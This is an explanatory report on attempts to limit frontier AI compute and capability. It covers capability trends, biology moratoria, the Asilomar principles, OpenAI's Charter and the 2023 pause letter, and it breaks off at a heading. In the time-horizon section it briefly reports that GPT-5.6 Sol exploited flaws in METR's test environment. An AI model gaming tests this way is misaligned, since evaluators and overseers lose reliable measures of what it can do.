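# Limits on frontier AI capability and compute: what was promised, what was required, and what developers built

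## What can be limited, and how to tell whether a limit worked

Limits on frontier AI are promises, policies and laws meant to restrict how capable AI systems become, how much computing power goes into them, or how quickly either grows. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since 2023, researchers have asked AI developers to pause, companies have published policies under which they would stop, and governments have imposed legal duties for the largest models. Developers have also withheld finished models and interrupted training. These actions alone don't show whether developers built anything different, later or smaller as a result. Judging that requires knowing which stages of a model's development a limit can affect and how fast the field was already moving.

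### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and has it predict each next token. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The model's average error on text held out of training is its log-perplexity, a measure used in the ceilings proposed in November 2026.

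Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. Since OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Running a model after training is called inference, and each run takes computing power. Developers usually use a model internally before they offer it to anyone else.

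The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. For pretraining a simple estimate serves well:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations on the way to a prediction (one multiplication, one addition) and in about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

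6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That puts the model above the 10^25 FLOP line in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 line in American rules.

The estimate covers pretraining only, so a compute limit that relies on it can miss capability gains from post-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 less than a month later. It made R1 by further post-training of the same pretrained model, so the formula gives both models the same compute estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in the field, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). V3 scores 133 on the index and R1 scores 140, and the 90 per cent intervals around the two scores do not overlap.

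### Where a limit can take hold

Training compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer chooses N and D before the run starts, and so knows the figure in advance, and because very large data centres are hard to hide. But it is only a proxy, as the case of R1 illustrates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as update the number. So far, laws have mostly used compute as a threshold and not as a cap. Developers above the threshold take on duties but may still train as large a model as they like.

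A limit on capability more directly targets what people worry about, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing pathogens. But a developer can only forecast these skills, not test for them, until the model is at least partly trained, and by then the developer has already used much of the compute.

Limits on release restrict who outside the company may use a model, but they don't prevent the model from existing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching outside users. The gap between what exists and what the public can use is now wide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models there that contributed much of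 the speed-up in the company's own research. Their training runs had ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. A developer that withholds a model can therefore still use it to build the next one, unless a separate limit covers internal use.

A limit can also apply to pace, letting developers keep improving their models but no faster than an agreed rate. This requires a measure of capability whose units stay the same size from year to year, which nobody quite has.

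### What counts as an effect

Suppose a company signs a pledge, or a law comes into force. What happens next may be a change in any of these:

- what the company says, for instance in a new policy document or a public commitment
- its testing and paperwork, such as evaluations before release or reports to a regulator
- its releases: which models it offers, to whom, when and with what safeguards
- when it trains, if it starts a run later or stops one part-way
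- what it trains, if it builds a smaller model, leaves out a skill or drops a project

A limit alters development itself only if it changes when a developer trains or what it trains. A limit can bind without doing this, because it binds whenever it makes a developer do something it would not otherwise have done. For example, a company that tests its models for biological-weapons skill only because a law requires it is bound, even if it trains exactly as before. Limits that leave development unchanged are not necessarily worth less. Good testing or a restricted release can prevent harm without slowing development, and many people who favour such measures want that outcome.

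The categories overlap slightly. Delaying a release can reduce the revenue available to pay for the next training run, and safety work can take researchers away from capability work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the documented working weeks its researchers gave to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved over. Some capability work may have gone undone as a result, but the figure alone is not evidence of a slower or smaller model.

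### Why effects are hard to establish

It is hard to tell whether a limit worked because nobody can see what would have happened without it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, they watch one another closely, and most of the promises and laws apply to several of them at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The usual substitute is the past trend, but it is imperfect because it already reflects whatever caution developers were exercising at the time. Limits may therefore have been slowing progress all along even if the trend never changed.

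It is also hard to judge why a model was delayed. A developer may hold a model back because it costs too much to run, or because a rival's is better, and then describe the delay as a safety measure. From outside, this looks the same as a delay made for safety. A delay is weak evidence of restraint if the developer gave up nothing by it. It helps to ask whether the developer kept training and using the model in the meantime, and whether it had named in advance the safeguard it was waiting for.

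Shortages can also cause a slowdown that nobody chose. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI notes in an analysis of who uses the world's AI chips that once their share is high, their growth will depend much more on total production and could fall. Training runs are also approaching a practical maximum length. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027 (the 90 per cent interval runs from 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth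 in training compute since 2018. If training compute grows more slowly in 2027 or 2028, that alone will not show that a pledge or law from 2026 caused the slowdown.

Finally, most of the evidence belongs to the companies. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on private information. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary that METR (2026) published in June of its tests on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

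### The trends behind any slowdown

Training compute is the oldest baseline. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. For frontier language models, it puts growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

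Many of these figures are estimates, because developers often do not publish N, D or the hardware they used. In July 2026 the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some thirteen times the Llama figure. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Either Grok 4 was ahead of the trend when it came out, or growth has slowed, or somebody has trained a larger model and kept the figure private. Public figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the three differ greatly in what they imply about whether anyone has held back.

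The ECI measures results instead of inputs. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace increased in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

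METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

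That first reservation also applies to the public index, because Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. Nobody has shown that a point of benchmark score is the same amount of capability at 130 as at 160, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth anywhere on the thermometer. If the points are unequal, capability could be speeding up or slowing down even when scores rise in a straight line. This objection seems right, and it is a particular problem for any rule about pace. The ECI can still show that one model is better than another, and roughly when a given score first appeared.

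METR's time horizon is meant to avoid this problem by using a unit people understand. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a range of tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. It measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon was about 110 minutes.

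From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

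Time-horizon estimates become less reliable as the horizons get longer. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Before the November update added longer tasks, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and noted that it does not test every model. Cheating adds further uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment so often that its result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

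The tasks are also cleaner than real work, because most are self-contained software problems with answers that a program can check. In OpenAI's own research, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, but these tasks are far shorter than a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task an AI can complete in real research. Naam adds that the gap is widening, so he disputes the rate of growth as well as the level. One weakness of OpenAI's figures is that staff may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

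With all those reservations, the trends do give a sense of how large a halt would have to be before anyone could see it. Simple arithmetic on the current rates gives the ground that a developer moving at the trend would lose:

| Measure | Current pace | Lost in two weeks | Lost in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | fivefold a year | about 6 per cent | a factor of 2.2 |
| ECI | 14 points a year | half a point | 7 points |
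| 50 per cent time horizon | doubles every 3.6 months | about 9 per cent | a factor of 3.2 |

The 90 per cent interval around Claude Fable 5's ECI score is more than 6 points wide. A two-week halt would change scores by less than that, and a six-month halt by only slightly more. Even a six-month halt by one company can be hidden by a rival's release, because the frontier line follows whichever developer is ahead. Public scores also lag behind training. A company with three finished but unreleased models, as Anthropic had in October 2026, could stop training altogether and still release new models for months.

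## Early calls for caution and the biology moratorium behind them

In January 2017 more than a hundred AI researchers and other experts met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on principles for developing AI. Biologists had met there in 1975 to decide how to resume some experiments they had halted. People often cite that halt as evidence that AI developers could stop too. It held, as did two later halts in virology, but under conditions that AI only partly shares.

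### What the biologists stopped

By 1974 biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) and grow the result in the bacterium *E. coli*. The product is called recombinant DNA. In a letter to the journal *Science* that July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

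- building plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or an antibiotic resistance they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

*E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so an engineered gene might spread. For work that joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the letter's eleven signatories asked only that researchers think hard before starting.

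They said the halt should last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods for keeping the molecules from spreading. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on potential risk with little data, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The letter cites unpublished results by three of its signers, Boyer, Davis and Hogness, so some of them were giving up their own work.

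Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Time's *Doomsday* compares the call for the moratorium with a 1939 appeal by a handful of physicists, who asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use.

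The general halt lasted seven months. At Asilomar in February 1975, the biologists agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched each experiment's estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous kinds. In June 1976 the NIH turned this agreement into guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities. The guidelines also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory for riskier work, and prohibited a few classes of experiment. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules as biologists came to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. The biologists had delayed certain experiments and changed how they did them, while the field as a whole kept growing.

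### The halts in virology

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such work in January 2012. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more than 60 days to write rules. In January 2013 the researchers lifted it for countries that had decided on conditions for the work, while laboratories with American funding waited for new federal guidance.

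In October 2014 the US government imposed a halt of its own, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals, and it asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said 21 projects were halted. The NIH later let 10 of them go ahead, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work adapted the virus to mice so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines. Nearly half the projects won exemptions, which suggests that officials had at first defined the restricted research too broadly. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a panel to review the riskiest proposals before an agency funded them. Laboratories without federal funding could legally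 have continued such experiments during the pause.

### Why the halts held

Only a few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. A researcher who defied a halt risked losing grants from the NIH, which paid for much of the field. Scientists could tell before starting an experiment whether a halt covered it. Waiting also carried little competitive risk, because no company stood to lose a market to a rival in those months, and the scientists' main competitors were waiting too.

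The field had some commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers also became less disciplined as the stakes rose. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a rival to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.

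A later appeal failed when most of these conditions were missing. In 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to attempt heritable genetic changes in humans. By then gene-editing tools were cheap and thousands of laboratories had them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that whether a voluntary halt holds depends heavily on how many people could break it and what they would gain.

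Only a handful of developers build frontier AI, and a rule based on training compute can identify a class of training runs before they begin. But the money comes from competing investors and customers, so no single funder can stop development, and a developer that waits may lose a great deal.

### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, circulated the first prominent open letter on AI risk at a conference in Puerto Rico and made it public on 12 January 2015. Its more than 150 original signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk, the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind and Google's Peter Norvig. They called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to stop developing it. An accompanying twelve-page document sorted the problems into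 verification (whether engineers built the system right), validity (whether they built the right system), security, and control (whether they can fix a system they got wrong).

Bart Selman of Cornell University, who signed the letter, said its purpose was to get researchers and developers to pay more attention to safety. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who circulated it, wanted common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was exaggerating the danger. People who shared Etzioni's view were unlikely to sign a request to build less. The letter helped bring in a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, who gave the money to the Future of Life Institute for safety research within days.

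The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of the meeting two years later. There are 23 principles, and 5,720 people have signed them. The nineteenth, titled "Capability Caution", advises that, without a consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The signatories were warning one another not to assume that AI would level off at some comfortable point, such as just below human ability. They proposed no limit on capability and named no level at which a developer should stop. One could argue that people should set a limit if no reliable natural one exists, but the principles do not go that far.

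The signatories agreed that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, which a developer can do while training as fast as it likes. The only arms race they said should be avoided was one in lethal autonomous weapons. They wanted "strict safety and control measures" for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, but did not describe the measures or say who would judge them. Leading developers did not propose specific limits until November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*.

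California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution, which includes them in full (the text is on LegiScan), but the resolution creates no legal duties. In their letter, the biologists had named particular experiments, a funder who could act and the conditions for starting again, and the AI principles had no equivalent of any of these. It would have been hard to say which training runs were dangerous in 2017, when the most celebrated systems played board games. But Berg's group had no demonstrated harm to point to either, and it still defined what it was worried about.

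### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

One early text, OpenAI's Charter, did contain a developer's promise to stop. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published it in April 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

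TNW (2018) reported that OpenAI would stop its research in that event. Clark (2018), who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told a congressional committee that the Charter "governs" how the organisation approached its mission.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival project and help it instead would have removed one competitor without capping capability, and OpenAI's help might have brought the other project to AGI sooner. The hope was that the remaining project could take its time with nobody close behind. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close to AGI, value-aligned and careful enough. The promise did not apply if OpenAI was ahead. The same Charter committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

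When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors received nothing. Its need for money soon conflicted with this commitment. That July it announced a partnership with Microsoft and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to a *New Yorker* account of the negotiations, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, had put preserving the merge-and-assist clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. In June, Amodei found that the contract now let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral witness. But if the account is right, barely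 a year after publishing the Charter, OpenAI could no longer promise a merger without Microsoft's consent.

No public record shows OpenAI invoking the promise. The closest event came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* cites two people briefed on the matter, who said the board asked Amodei to replace Altman and possibly merge the companies, and that he declined both. Participants disagree about how serious the idea was. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Sutskever said the talks collapsed over practical obstacles. He also recalled that other board members favoured a merger, but one of them, Helen Toner, disputes this in a post reproduced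 by the Marketing AI Institute. None of these accounts mentions the Charter's trigger, and the leadership crisis is enough to explain the approach.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has dropped the promise. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its new for-profit corporation would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it would use. Six months later, Altman (2026) set out a new list in *Our principles* that omits the promise. He instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could in theory cover more situations than the old clause, but it has no trigger and does not specify anything OpenAI would give up. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the commitment to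 step aside, but in June 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact. Altman also pledged to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but his post does not explain this omission. OpenAI appears to have stopped relying on the promise without withdrawing it.

### What the signatories built up to 2022

Several people who signed the 2017 principles helped build the largest language models of the next five years. The compute figures in the table are estimates, calculated as six times the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens.

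| Model | Developer | 2017 signatory among its authors | Parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher, December 2021 | DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| PaLM, April 2022 | Google | Jeff Dean | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

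OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It has not published the model's size, but Epoch AI estimates that training used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 67 times as much as GPT-3. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-3's publication, the increase would have been about 37-fold. Epoch AI's rate of 4.4-fold a year implies that training compute grew about 140,000-fold in the eight years after the 2015 letter.

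None of this broke the letter or the principles, because the signatories had never promised to train less. The figures do rule out a large slowdown relative to the earlier trend. They are still consistent with a small effect, but it is hard to see how these texts would have produced one.

They may also have influenced, for example, research agendas and decisions about what to publish. OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2023 it cited both safety and competition when it withheld GPT-4's technical details.

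### Laboratories founded out of concern

Concern about AI may have sped up its development. People who expect very powerful AI, and fear what a careless developer would do with it, have a reason to build it first, or at least to be among the first. That takes money and computing power, which they can get only by producing impressive models. Those models attract more investors and put pressure on rivals. If the founders later stop trusting one another, some leave and start another competitor.

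Some of the people who warned about AI also founded companies to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Musk signed the 2015 letter and eleven months later became co-chair of the newly founded OpenAI with Altman. According to the founding announcement, republished by the Future of Life Institute (2015), funders had pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI says that by early 2018 he wanted to merge it into Tesla, his car company, as a counterweight to Google, and that he left when his co-founders refused, planning to build a competitor within Tesla. In 2023 he signed the letter asking developers to pause and also launched his own AI laboratory, xAI.

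Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they left because OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises research by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, who found plenty of evidence for this but also years of personal slights and struggles over who controlled the language models. Sutskever also left OpenAI, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that he and Amodei both compiled memos on Altman's alleged deceptions before starting their own companies. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to something like a race to build ever more powerful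 models.

It is harder to show that the field would have moved more slowly without these laboratories. Training compute was growing quickly in 2010, years before OpenAI existed, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google had the money and staff to build large models without OpenAI's example. But OpenAI was the first to show how much language models improved when made much larger, and Amodei was a key figure behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The people most worried about the technology therefore helped produce the evidence that persuaded others to invest in it. They probably made large language models arrive sooner, though any estimate of how much sooner, whether months or years, is a guess.

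Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He argues that since several organisations can build it anyway, a careful developer at the frontier can make the whole industry safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Competition for staff drives much of this effect. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. He denies that the idea means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

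The recruiting mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. It also works best for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a safety policy or testing models before release. Training more slowly is different because a rival that copies it gives up part of its position. Amodei concedes part of the objection. He writes that a company does more to raise others' standards when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He now looks to legislation as well as Anthropic's example to slow development.

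## Open letters asking developers to pause training

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause training, which neither the 2015 letter nor the Asilomar principles had done. A public argument about AI followed and lasted the rest of the year, but there is no sign that any developer stopped a training run because of the letter. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the means to slow down later.

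### What the 2023 signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If developers could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers could continue selling existing models and doing other AI research.

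The signatories based part of their case on a statement OpenAI had written a month earlier, which said that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute for new models. The signatories wrote, "We agree. That point is now."

By early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories were the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's list of prominent signatories also included three DeepMind researchers, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

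Developers could not have applied the threshold "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had kept the model's size, data and training compute secret, so a rival could not tell whether a planned training run would be larger. Epoch AI's figure of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute is an outside estimate. The signatories also did not define "powerful". Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute wrote of models "larger than GPT-4" and suggested training compute as the measure, but it did not propose a number.

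A model's size can also be a poor guide to its ability. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, it reported 71 per cent on a standard programming test, compared with the 67 per cent OpenAI had published for GPT-4. Claude 2 scored well below GPT-4 on a broad test of academic knowledge. Most people would have called GPT-4 the more powerful model, but someone worried about AI that writes malicious code could have chosen Claude 2.

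*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, proposes a different trigger for a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would also pause related work. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This trigger follows the danger more closely than a comparison with one product, but it depends on good tests, and there were few in 2023. The 2023 signatories had no test to cite and did not name anyone to verify compliance.

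### The six months that followed

The letter, dated 22 March 2023, asked for a six-month pause, which would have run to 22 September. Earlier in March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude on the same day, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later. Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March.

In April, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sam Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). An earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time", he said, adding that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also thought the signatories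 had overlooked the safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The same month, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported that OpenAI also had a technical reason to wait, because Altman no longer expected model size alone to bring the next advances. By contrast, an Anthropic fundraising document that leaked in April described a planned model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would need around 10^25 FLOP and a billion dollars over eighteen months.

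In May, Google released PaLM 2 and announced that it was already training a successor, Gemini. Six days later, Altman told a Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. In June he was still saying that GPT-5 was nowhere close. At the end of that month, the start-up Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion and said it was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips.

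Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) describes the supposed pause as "more like a firing gun". In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Musk publicly announced xAI, and Meta released Llama 2. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the estimate for GPT-4. xAI trained a 33-billion-parameter prototype over the summer. In early September, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Days after the six months ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

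Many of these events did not violate the letter's terms as written, though. Llama 2 and Falcon were trained with much less compute than the estimated amount for GPT-4. Musk can be accused of hypocrisy for founding a competitor, but xAI does not appear to have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 in those months. xAI itself said that its first public model, released in November, was weaker than GPT-4.

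Gemini was the clearest case of a developer continuing the kind of training that the signatories wanted to pause. Google announced in the second month of the proposed pause that it was training the model, and released it in December 2023. It claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training this version took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4.

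OpenAI is a harder case because it did hold off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, wrote in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that GPT-5 was "essentially the only thing" the letter would have paused, and that it did seem to be on pause. He guessed that preliminary tests had led OpenAI to wait. OpenAI did not announce until May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, so the gap was much longer than six months. But Altman never attributed the wait to the letter, and within weeks of its publication he had described waiting as OpenAI's existing plan. As far as anyone can tell, the letter was therefore not a binding limit on OpenAI, and Google's behaviour is good evidence that it wasn't one on Google. Smaller effects, such as a hesitant executive putting off a decision by a few weeks, would be invisible from outside.

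### Effects on politics

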